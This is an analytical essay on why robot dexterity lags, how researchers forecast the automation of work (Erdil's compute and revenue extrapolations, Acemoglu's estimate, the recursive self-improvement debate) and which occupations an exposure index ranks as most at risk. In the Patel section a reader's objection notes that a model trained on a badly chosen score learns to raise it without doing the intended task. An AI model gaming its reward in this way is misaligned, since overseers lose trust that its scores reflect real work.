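Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fails to pick up a fallen match and takes four times as long to light one. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and muscles and tendons have their own sensors for stretch and force.

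Brooks argued more broadly that machine learning succeeded elsewhere because people already had ways to record the relevant information. Speech transcription programs learned from audio already processed with methods that were developed for telephones and preserved what a listener needs. Image programs used camera technology designed for human eyes, and language models learned from writing. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, transmit it and play it back. He concluded that a robot that learns only from video lacks the information that makes hands dexterous, and that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

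Physical Intelligence's results are the obvious reply. Holson told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*) that a camera on the robot's wrist lets it see forces indirectly, because the rubber on its fingers bends and the bread sags under the knife, so touch is apparently not the only way to get this information. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, has a different objection. He told Quanta that today's robots are very capable when a person controls them remotely, so he thinks the main thing missing is better control. The operator usually feels little or nothing of what the robot touches, which suggests that a good enough brain can manage without much touch.

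But it manages slowly, as did the woman with numb fingertips, who lit the match in the end. Physical Intelligence's robots may have been slow for other reasons, but the results are what we would expect if sight can replace touch with some loss of speed and reliability. Kuindersma saw no prospect of useful autonomous humanoids that control only position and ignore force. Robot makers seem unwilling to rely on sight alone. Figure added touch sensors to its Helix 02 system, and *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes new hands with touch sensing and force control for 1X's Neo, though the robot still lacked reliable autonomy.

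### Is there enough data?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, agrees that robots lack data but emphasizes the amount. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train language models. Robots have far less data. Simulation works for acrobatics but has mostly failed for work with the hands. Videos of people do not record their exact movements in three dimensions. Operating a robot by remote control does, but eight hours of work yields only eight hours of data.

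Reporting bias and tacit knowledge both contribute to the shortage of data on physical skills. Physical Intelligence points out that nobody posts instructions for how to move your arm when you scrub a pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words. The company concludes that Moravec's paradox is really about scarce data. An experiment by Anthropic supports the idea that text leaves out physical skill. Language models were far worse at handling objects when they controlled robots directly than when they had help from a model trained to turn camera images into arm movements.

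In 2026 companies tried to fill the gap with recordings of people. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained a model on more than a million hours of first-person video, about 170 years of waking life. Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技) reported in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that Figure's collection, called Index, was growing by about 35 minutes every second. At that rate, 2,100 times real time, Figure would need 48 years to collect 100,000 years of recordings.

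But Goldberg's number is a poor target, because it measures how much text language models had, and nobody knows how much experience a robot needs. A year of video also contains very different information from a year of reading. Goldberg argued that robots would need more data because physical work is more complicated, but Physical Intelligence's robots learned to turn a sock from eight hours of demonstrations on top of their earlier training. It is harder to estimate how much data it would take to make such a skill work everywhere. Holson thought each step towards that took about ten times as much.

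Goldberg's solution is to use conventional engineering to build robots useful enough to sell, and let them collect data as they work. His example is Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort packages in warehouses.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The best evidence about transfer came in September 2026, when Figure tested a new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes around San Francisco. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels. Figure had collected no data in those homes, and it checked that the toys, towels and bedding were absent from the recordings it had used to teach the three tasks. A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole task without a safety intervention. In the living room, that meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys.

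爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reported that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A second version with the same design and task recordings, but without the earlier training on the human recordings in Index, succeeded in 9%. This directly answers Goldberg's doubt about learning from people, because that training was the only difference between the two versions.

Figure ran the test itself, and the robot had practised all three chores in other places, so it faced a new bed but no new kind of chore. A failure rate of 44% is also far from the standard of a warehouse, and would mean four or five failures a day at ten chores a day. Salvador (2026) likewise saw a substantial gap between these results and dependable housework in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. In April, Ticong (2026) had cited a figure from Stanford's AI Index in *Humanoid Robot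 Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, according to which robots failed at about 88% of household tasks. The tasks were different, so the two numbers do not show progress from 12% to 56% in five months.

Other companies worked on robots that learn new tasks quickly. The start-up Generalist taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana flat against the table and swept with that, according to 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026). Generalist and Skild both announced in August that their latest models could learn a task from one demonstration. These are the companies' own accounts of their successes. Physical Intelligence offered its models to other developers in October, but the developers still had to upload their own data and fine-tune a model for each application, according to *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026).

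### Two hard easy tasks that gave way

Computer vision used to be as common an example of Moravec's paradox as robotics. Around 2012 and 2013, programs became much better at recognising objects, and people stopped citing it. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the science by the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. They had not yet used graphics processors, which later made it practical to train large networks. Brooks adds that the networks' structure also helped. They learned to recognise a cat in the same way wherever it appeared in the picture, a design that Kunihiko Fukushima based on studies of the brains of cats and monkeys.

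When people drop examples that machines have mastered, they add to the selection effect described earlier, because the list of hard easy tasks then includes only tasks that machines are still bad at.

Driving has been much slower to automate. Google had self-driving cars on public roads in 2009. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran the project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. A year later the president of Lyft predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, and Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. By September 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, ran robotaxis in 11 cities and had fewer crashes than human drivers where it operated, but nobody could buy a fully self-driving car. Autonomous cars had been able to drive themselves most of the time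 for years. The remaining obstacles were rare situations, legal resistance and the work of running a fleet.

Handling objects resembles vision in that one general method improves as companies add data, and scores can rise quickly. But mistakes happen in the real world, as they do in driving, and the last few per cent take longest. Handling is harder than driving in one respect, because it requires contact with objects, which a car only has to avoid. Robots also break down. Agility found that some of its robots fell over when they crouched because a circuit board had gradually bent and disconnected a cable, a fault that appeared only after thousands of steps. Agility was still keeping its working robots in enclosures away from people. 1X planned to put robots in homes by the end of 2026, but excluded families with young children from its tests.

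Narayanan warns that the paradox falsely reassures people that, because robotics is hard, they need not worry yet about its effects on jobs or safety. He says a breakthrough could come at any time, as it did in vision. Progress over the past year supports him about what robots can do. In September 2025, Goldberg said that no robot could pick up a wine glass. By the following February, Rivière and Denain were describing one that moved glasses between a sink, a dishwasher and a cupboard. Holson revised an estimate for useful home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

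The case for a slow arrival is stronger when it rests on deployment. Holson's six years allow for the long time it takes to turn a video into a product, and Narayanan expects even breakthroughs to spread slowly, which he thinks gives people time to prepare. Goldberg told The Robot Report that the skilled trades were "very safe" for a long time. If his reason is that robots can't handle objects, that limitation could disappear as suddenly as it did for vision. If his reason is that an employer needs a machine that can work all day in a stranger's house without breaking anything, Waymo's 15 years are some evidence for his view.

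## How the gap enters forecasts of when work will be automated

Goldberg's view that the skilled trades are safe is a forecast, and any forecast of automation depends on how hard the remaining work is for machines. Forecasters who judge this difficulty by how hard the work is for people will also get their dates wrong. Forecast dates already vary widely. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thought AI might surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" within two or three years, and the economist William Nordhaus, who thought it might take more than a century.

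Erdil's own median forecast was about 20 years until remote work automation, the point at which AI can do every job that could be done entirely through a computer. He thought many people with earlier dates were extending an informal trend in the "impressiveness" of AI, although nobody knows how impressive a system must become before it can do most office jobs.

### Extrapolating from what AI can already do

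Seven weeks earlier, *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) had compared two ways of making such forecasts more explicit. A forecaster can look at what AI does now, measure how fast that has changed, and extend the trend. The forecaster can instead start from what a task requires, such as computation, data and feedback, and treat the human brain as proof that certain amounts of these are enough.

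Economists often prefer to extrapolate from past progress. In 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. At the rate they reported, human-level AI was a century or more away.

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne made a related assumption in their influential 2013 estimate of which jobs computers could take over. They wrote that what computers can do must "ultimately depend upon the ability of a programmer to write a set of procedures". Within a decade, programs that learned from examples were doing many tasks for which nobody had written the procedures. Frey and Osborne also expected computers to do best where success is easy to measure. This second expectation has held up much better, but for a reason they did not give. Developers can train a model by reinforcement learning when they can score its attempts.

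After 2012 the most successful programs learned from labelled examples, and some economists began to describe AI as "prediction machines" that would make predictions cheap. The description still fits language models in a sense, because they predict the next word, but it gave nobody a reason to expect that such a model would write software or draw pictures.

Erdil also reproduces a table of AI's abilities that Andrew Ng published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that stood out by 2025. These omissions were not mistakes, because Ng was describing what AI could do at the time. They would have misled only someone who expected the AI of 2025 to do the same things better and more cheaply.

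These examples show that extrapolation can fail badly, but Erdil chose them to make that point. Forecasts that start from the brain have failed too, including Moravec's about household robots. Ray Kurzweil's best-known forecast of this kind cannot be judged yet. In 1999 he estimated that the brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, assumed that chips would keep improving at the usual pace, and predicted human-level AI in 2029.

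Erdil recommends using each method for different tasks. He considers extrapolation the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at a minimal level. Tasks that AI cannot do at all have no trend to extrapolate, and he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from these tasks.

### Acemoglu's 0.7%

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to economic output over ten years. As Erdil reconstructs it, the calculation has three inputs:

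- About 20% of tasks in the United States, weighted by wages, were exposed to automation by language models.
- It would pay to automate about 23% of the exposed tasks.
- Automating a task would cut its total cost by about 15%, because it would save 30% of the labour cost and labour makes up half of the total.

Multiplying them gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 = 0.0069, or about 0.7%. That is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Erdil gets 0.8% because he converts a 15% cut in costs into a 17.6% rise in productivity.

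Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for what he calls "LLMs, but better". He objects that in the next ten years AI will learn to do tasks it could not do at all when Acemoglu wrote. The calculation does not account for this, because the 20% comes from a 2023 study of what language models could do or might soon do.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If half of all tasks became exposed and 80% of those were profitable to automate, the same 15% saving would produce a gain of 6%. If AI also saved 90% of the labour cost, the gain would be 18%. The 23% is especially uncertain because it comes from a study of computer vision, whose economics may be quite different from those of language models.

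Erdil's objection does not establish the right inputs. An economist could accept that AI will soon be able to do far more and still defend a low number by arguing that companies will take more than ten years to reorganise their work around it. That claim about companies would need its own evidence.

The study that produced the 20% figure also found that tasks requiring scientific skills were less exposed to language models. Erdil used an evolutionary argument to predict that these tasks would be more exposed in the long run, and the proofs of 2026 support his prediction, at least for mathematics.

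### A 20% chance by 2030

For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil starts from the fact that brains can do them. He argues that about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would be enough to run a network for any mental task a person can do, and about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be enough to train it, given as much data as a person takes in while growing up and a learning algorithm that fits in well under 100 MB. He bases the limit on the algorithm's size on the size of the genome.

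By 2025, developers could supply everything except the algorithm for most tasks. Computation has since become even less of a constraint. Our World in Data reported Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 940 times Erdil's figure for a human upbringing.

To estimate when researchers might find the algorithm, Erdil treated the search for it as a computation of unknown size. Evolution found such an algorithm, and he estimated from the physical limits on computing that it could have done at most 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP of useful computation. People had so far used between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. He assumed that the search was equally likely to end in each tenfold step between that amount and 10<sup>45</sup>.

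There are 15 such steps from 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>45</sup>. Erdil expected total spending to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which is three steps, so the chance of success was 3/15, or 20%. He halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. He argued that the true figure should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power and can copy a trained model as often as they like.

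The growth assumption looks reasonable. According to Our World in Data, the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it increases a thousandfold in less than five years. The assumed range is more doubtful.

| FLOP spent so far | Most the search could need | Growth by 2030 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>45</sup> | 1,000-fold | 3/15 = 20% |
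| 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>45</sup> | 1,000-fold | 3/19 = 16% |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>45</sup> | 100-fold | 2/15 = 13% |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>40</sup> | 1,000-fold | 3/10 = 30% |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>35</sup> | 1,000-fold | 3/5 = 60% |

The chance depends heavily on the upper limit and hardly at all on the starting point, even though the starting point is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. An upper limit of 10<sup>45</sup> is probably too high, because evolution had to produce livers and immune systems as well as brains, and it worked by trial and error, whereas researchers can reason about why a method failed and borrow ideas from one another. A lower limit would raise the chance. But giving every step the same odds only expresses ignorance, and the search might depend on something other than computation.

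The 20% is therefore a weak estimate, but it shows that someone who knows nothing about the missing algorithm should not put the chance near zero. On the same assumptions, the chance reaches 50% after seven and a half steps, which would be in the late 2030s if spending kept growing at the same pace.

### From Nvidia's revenue to the world's wages

In April 2025, Erdil returned to extrapolation, this time extending a financial trend rather than a trend in abilities. No benchmark measured how much remote work AI could do. Labour's share of the American economy had barely moved, so extending that trend would have put automation a century or more away. He chose the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI and publishes its accounts every quarter.

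Erdil then estimated how much revenue would correspond to remote work automation, using the wages of the people who do such work. Wages and other labour income make up about 60% of American output, and jobs that people could do from home account for 46% of wages. That comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the same share everywhere would give roughly $30 trillion. He reduced this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

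If Nvidia's revenue had kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would have reached $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But Erdil thought it had been growing by a constant amount since early 2023, adding about $20 billion to the annual rate each quarter. On that trend, reaching $20 trillion would take centuries, which he considered far too pessimistic. He settled on a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

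He expected a slowdown because other industries had slowed. Internet companies' revenue grew from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling about once a year. Adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since then.

Nvidia's growth has not slowed much so far. Its revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Annualized, that is a rise from $228 billion to $463 billion, or an average of $59 billion a quarter, three times the amount Erdil had in mind. Growth may be about to slow. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company projects revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, in which case quarterly growth would fall from 20% to 12%.

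The table below shows Erdil's three paths when they start from the October figures. The last column uses a lower threshold that a critic of the essay proposed.

| Path of Nvidia's revenue | Years to $20 trillion | Years to $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing by 103% a year | 5 | 2 |
| Growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling | 16 | 3 |
| Keeps adding $235 billion a year | 83 | 7 |

On the middle path, revenue reaches $20 trillion in about 2043, close to the date implied by Erdil's median estimate in 2025. On the fastest path, it reaches that level in early 2032, slightly sooner than if it took the seven or eight years he calculated for constant growth.

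Lowering the threshold changes the dates as much as the choice of path does. The critic argued that AI companies might keep only a tenth of the value they create, so a threshold of $2 trillion in revenue would be enough. At the time, their revenue was about $20 billion a year and tripling annually. At that rate, it would have reached $2 trillion in a little over four years, but the critic gave only about a 30% chance that growth would stay that fast.

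The case for a lower threshold is strong, because work usually becomes much cheaper once it is automated. Computers now do sums that would have occupied billions of clerks, and nobody pays anything like those clerks' wages for them. If several companies offered AI that could do an accountant's job, competition would probably push its price far below an accountant's salary. But there is little reason to think a tenth is the right fraction, and on the middle path the dates for a tenth and for the whole are 13 years apart.

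Nvidia's revenue is also an indirect measure of automation, because companies buy chips for work they hope to automate later, and some of those hopes may be wrong. There is little sign yet of idle chips, since Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for the words AI models produce appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Nvidia's revenue also leaves out rival chips such as Google's TPUs.

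### Does AI's speed advantage shrink?

In his forecast, Erdil applies Moravec's paradox to the speed of AI. He thinks machines quickly became far faster and cheaper than people mainly at tasks the brain does badly. As AI takes on tasks the brain does well, he expects its advantage to shrink and eventually disappear. He therefore doubts that the common assumption will keep holding, that once a machine can do a task at all, it will soon do it far faster and more cheaply than a person.

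He says computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at work that takes agency, such as researching and writing a report, which OpenAI's Deep Research does by searching the web and summarising what it finds. Reasoning models and agents are slow because they write a lot of intermediate text before each answer or action.

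But part of the decline may reflect how long people have worked on each program. Engineers had been speeding up computer arithmetic for 80 years and translation software for decades, whereas Deep Research was new. A fairer comparison would measure each program's advantage the same length of time after machines first matched people at the task, for instance two years.

A later example also does not fit the sequence. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize, in 88 hours. This was one of the newest things AI could do, and people had worked on the problem for decades. The example is consistent with Moravec's paradox, but it suggests that the advantage depends on the kind of task, and that we cannot infer it from how recently machines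 learned to do the task.

Critics of Erdil's essay added that a model's speed depends partly on how much companies pay. By 2025, companies could already pay more to run a model over ten times faster than usual. If fast work is very valuable in a few areas, such as AI research, companies will pay for it there first, even if it is far too expensive for ordinary office work.

### All the chips and all the brains

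If AI is no more efficient than the brain at the last tasks to be automated, automating remote work will take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now. Erdil therefore asked when the world's chips would have more computing power than all human brains. Eight billion brains at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each total 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 totalled about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, one two-thousandth as much.

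He projected 20 years ahead. If chips kept getting cheaper at the usual pace, a dollar would buy about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP/s, more than ten times the total for all human brains. He took that year as a sensible default date for when AI's work would become more important to the economy than people's.

Growth since then has been much faster than the projection needs. Going from 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> in 20 years takes 1.66-fold growth a year. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds slower growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped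 Google chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You). That is about half of what Erdil counted for all of Nvidia's chips less than two years before.

Applying those two growth rates to Erdil's starting figure gives a rough total for the end of 2026.

| What is counted | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre chips, end of 2024 | 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
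| The same after two years of growth at 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year | 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 4.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| A billion people during a 40-hour week, averaged over the whole week | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| All human brains | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Erdil's projection for about 2045 | 10<sup>26</sup> |

If these growth rates continued, the chips would overtake all human brains between about 2031 and 2033. These rates cannot continue for long unless chips become cheaper much faster, because spending on them would soon outgrow the world economy. But just a few more years of such growth would bring the date forward by a decade.

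It may also be wrong to compare the chips with all human brains, because most people do not do remote work, and those who do spend most of the week doing something else. Nobody in this debate has counted the world's remote workers, but if there were a billion, each working 40 hours a week, the chips would catch up with them in 2028 or 2029.

The estimate for a single brain is uncertain as well. Carlsmith's range ran from a hundredth of Erdil's figure to a hundred times that figure, and at 2.5-fold annual growth, a factor of 100 moves the date by about five years in either direction. Counting FLOP may also miss improvements in how well chips run AI. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

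The updated comparison gives dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Overtaking the brains would not be enough to automate work, because developers would still need the algorithms that Erdil's earlier essay described as missing.

Erdil had another reason to doubt that AI would need much less computing power than people do. In 2025 the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100, which is close to world output per person, and this figure had not grown since ChatGPT's release even though the models had become far better. A critic replied that the chip market explains the figure. An H100's worth of computing rented for about $2 an hour, or $17,500 a year. As long as manufacturers can keep making chips, competition keeps the rent close to what the chips cost, however useful the software becomes. So revenue per chip is poor evidence of how productive AI is.

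### Could automating AI research be enough?

Erdil's dates would be far too late if AI only had to automate AI research before it could do other kinds of work. AI systems could then improve their own software, and the improved systems would do the research even faster. People call this a software-only singularity because it would need no new chips. AI would automate remote work soon afterwards, since much better systems would presumably have the ordinary skills that earlier ones lacked.

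In April 2025, Erdil said he saw no reason why AI research should be much easier to automate than other remote work. He argued that people who expect it to be easier take too simple a view of a researcher's job. They think of it as writing code and reasoning about results, and overlook the messy details of a real workplace, just as outsiders think travel agents only make bookings.

He also thought that research would run short of chips and data. Suppose researchers spend five months of a project thinking and programming and another five waiting for experiments. If AI did the thinking and programming 100 times faster, the project would still take just over five months. But the argument fails if better thinking reduces the number of experiments needed. If the AI needed only a tenth as many, the project would take about 17 days.

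Finally, Erdil doubted that software progress could continue without more computing power. Many important improvements seem to work only in very large models, so researchers cannot discover them through small experiments.

Erdil admitted that these arguments were "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, within the next ten years, software progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's computing power no more than doubled. He still expected very fast growth eventually, but he thought AI would first automate much of the economy, and the richer economy would then produce the chips and data that AI research needs.

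His critics conceded part of the first reply. One agreed that AI research is not fundamentally easier to automate than other remote work. He still expected AI companies to automate it first, because they will try it first and have more data and expertise about their own work than about anyone else's. This is a good answer to a claim about which work will be automated first, but it does not show how far ahead of other remote work AI research would be.

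On the shortage of chips, the critics proposed a thought experiment in which everyone's brain ran 50 times slower and the cleverest person alive was only as clever as today's median person. Technology, they argued, would surely advance much more slowly. If so, making researchers 50 times faster and much cleverer should speed up progress a great deal.

The conclusion does not follow automatically. Taking away half of a restaurant's cooks may halve the number of meals, but doubling the cooks adds very few if the ovens are already full. The critics replied that it would be a strange coincidence if AI companies today had just enough researchers that extra thinking would no longer be useful.

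The two sides disagreed less about dates than one would expect from their argument. Erdil gave a 30% chance that remote work would be automated within ten years, and one of the critics gave 65% to 70%.

### What forecasters thought in November 2026

By late 2026 there was some evidence of acceleration. Patel, who had interviewed Erdil in 2025, collected several measurements. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of it a day to more than $7,000 over the summer.

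METR's figure measures the pace of progress, while the other two measure use. A doubling is substantial but well short of the tenfold acceleration to which Erdil had given a 10% chance, and Anthropic's computing power also grew over the same period.

Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. On 13 November he said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had changed his mind over about three months, and mathematics was an important reason. In 2024 models could solve hardly any of the problems in a high school competition.

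In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit his videos. He does not infer general ability from mathematics, which would be an example of the human-centred view. He argues only that AI research resembles the part of mathematics at which AI excels. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures is of limited value to them. AI companies mainly want a better score, and do not much mind whether anyone understands why a method works.

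He gives the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, as an example of an advance that required more persistence than deep theory. Researchers published it in 2017, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks they could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already known.

Cindy Wu, a reader, objected that choosing what to measure is most of the problem, because a model trained to raise a badly chosen score will learn to raise it without doing the intended task. Patel replied that several good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he had commissioned, which found that since 2019 better data had contributed more than better network designs to progress in the first stage of training. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered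 it better and generated more of it, and he thinks AI could learn to do both.

In his reply, Patel addresses whether anyone can measure success, but he says less about the resources needed to measure it, which may have held back the agents in Epoch AI's invention test. It is also unclear whether gains on his measures would carry over to video editing. He points out, though, that researchers developed the transformer for translation and reasoning models for mathematics and simple programming, and that both turned out to be useful for much else.

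Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, draw a different conclusion from the same progress. They too expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between verifiable tasks, on which most tests of AI research rely, and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

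They also think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the effects of AI more than AI's abilities will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want to find out whether institutions could make the trials faster, so they do not treat today's delays as permanent.

This disagreement with Patel arises partly because the two sides are discussing different events. He forecasts when AI will be able to do the work of the best experts, while they are concerned with when that will change hospitals and offices. Both could be right if AI matched the best medical researchers in 2030 but patients noticed little until 2040. The two sides do disagree about whether success at verifiable tasks will spread to open-ended ones within a few years.

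Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated the question on 27 November with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel summarises Erdil's estimate as around 20%, while Erdil himself said 10% to 20% over three years. The year before, Erdil had given a similar event about a 10% chance over ten years. He had therefore moved a long way towards his critics, although he defined the event differently each time.

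Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. His earlier median had implied about 2045 for remote work alone. If "full automation" includes physical work, his forecast had moved more than five years earlier. He also predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

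## Which jobs would go first, and what that would do to output and wages

Whatever the date of full automation, AI will affect some workers much earlier than others. Erdil's 2024 list of work that AI would automate early included the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill (such as novels, music and digital images), and large parts of senior management. He expected AI to take longer to automate the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons because that work requires dexterity.

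Erdil's list follows from his arguments about evolution and data. Programming is too new a skill to have helped our ancestors survive. It has also left a huge public record, because there are far more programmers than researchers and many of them share code on sites such as GitHub. Novels and music are at most as old as language, and the best artists are far better than typical ones. On this view, working in person does not protect a job. Erdil pointed out that teachers and pharmacists usually work in person but do not need complex perception or motor skills. Pay does not determine which jobs go first either, since surgeons are in the same group as plumbers.

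### An index built from the theory

An exposure index scores how much of an occupation's work a given technology could do. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, built one from Erdil's ideas. It covers about 19,000 tasks in more than 900 occupations, all from the O*NET catalogue. Language models gave each task 0, 1 or 2 on four factors, with 2 always meaning easiest to automate:

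- **Performance variance (PV).** A task scores 2 if equally trained professionals differ widely at it.
- **Data abundance (DA).** A task scores 2 if many digital examples of it exist.
- **Tacit knowledge (TK).** A task scores 2 if it requires little tacit knowledge.
- **Algorithmic efficiency gap (AG).** A task scores 2 if the brain has little built-in advantage at it, as with purely digital work.

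An occupation's score is the weighted average

E = Σ *w* × (PV + DA + TK + AG)/4 ÷ Σ *w*

where the weight *w* is 2 for tasks that O*NET considers core to the occupation and 1 for the rest. Suppose an occupation has one core task with scores of 2, 2, 0 and 2, and one minor task with scores of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The tasks average 1.5 and 0.25, and the occupation scores (2 × 1.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 1.1.

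Schaal averaged the answers of three models: OpenAI's o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers were among the most exposed workers, while riggers, power-line installers and quarry workers who split rock were among the least exposed. Of the broad occupational groups, management, STEM and the sciences ranked highest, and maintenance, agriculture and construction lowest. Exposure tended to rise with pay, so Schaal suggested that AI might reduce wage inequality if it replaces workers.

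Pharmacy technicians also scored near the top, but probably by mistake. Gemini, the weakest of the three models, gave high scores to nearly every job with "technician" in its title, including forest technicians. It also gave scores for only about 60% of the tasks.

### What the scores measure

The ranking agrees closely with Erdil's, but Schaal's instructions to the models made that almost inevitable. Schaal told them that high variance suggests evolution has not optimised people for a task, and gave debugging software as an example of a 2 for data and repairing plumbing as an example of a 0 for the efficiency gap. Schaal acknowledges that such examples may have influenced the results, and describes the index as a faithful implementation of the theory. The index is therefore useful for extending Erdil's short list to 900 occupations, but it is not evidence that the list is right.

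Schaal mainly checked the index by comparing it with that of Eloundou and colleagues, the source of the 20% in Acemoglu's calculation. They had asked people and GPT-4 whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. The two indices have a correlation of 0.72, which is about as high as anyone could expect, because the correlations between Schaal's three annotators ranged from 0.60 to 0.81.

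The agreement does little to support the part of the theory that comes from Moravec's paradox. Schaal also tested how well earlier indices predicted each factor separately. One extra point on Eloundou and colleagues' index was associated with 1.06 extra points on the efficiency gap and 0.74 on data, but only 0.18 on performance variance. The first two factors largely depend on whether a task is digital. The models may simply have identified office work, which language models could already help with in 2025.

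Schaal also reports negative relationships with three indices from before the era of large language models, including Frey and Osborne's, and interprets them as a change in the kind of work at risk of automation. But these results come from a regression that includes all the indices at once, so they mean that among occupations with the same score from Eloundou and colleagues, those that rank higher on an older index tend to rank lower on Schaal's. The simple correlations could look different. Schaal found a positive relationship with another older index, which compares job descriptions with AI patents. The older indices did not agree well with one another either. The one based on patents has a correlation of only 0.31 with one based on AI benchmarks.

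Schaal scores tacit knowledge on a reversed scale, where a task that needs a great deal of it scores 0. As pay rises, tacit knowledge rises and the score falls. The abstract is therefore correct that tacit knowledge has a positive relationship with wages, and a later passage is also correct in calling it the only factor with a negative one, because that passage refers to the score.

The definition is a more serious problem. The instructions describe tacit knowledge as something people gain "through education and especially experience", and treat years of training and seniority as signs of it. Employers pay more for both, so a link with wages is almost inevitable. Polanyi meant knowledge that people cannot put into words, and much of it is used in jobs that are neither senior nor well paid. A new waiter can carry four full glasses through a crowd without being able to explain how. Schaal's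 definition reintroduces the human-centred view that the index was intended to correct, because it counts this task as needing hardly any tacit knowledge and therefore as easy to automate.

### Employment since ChatGPT

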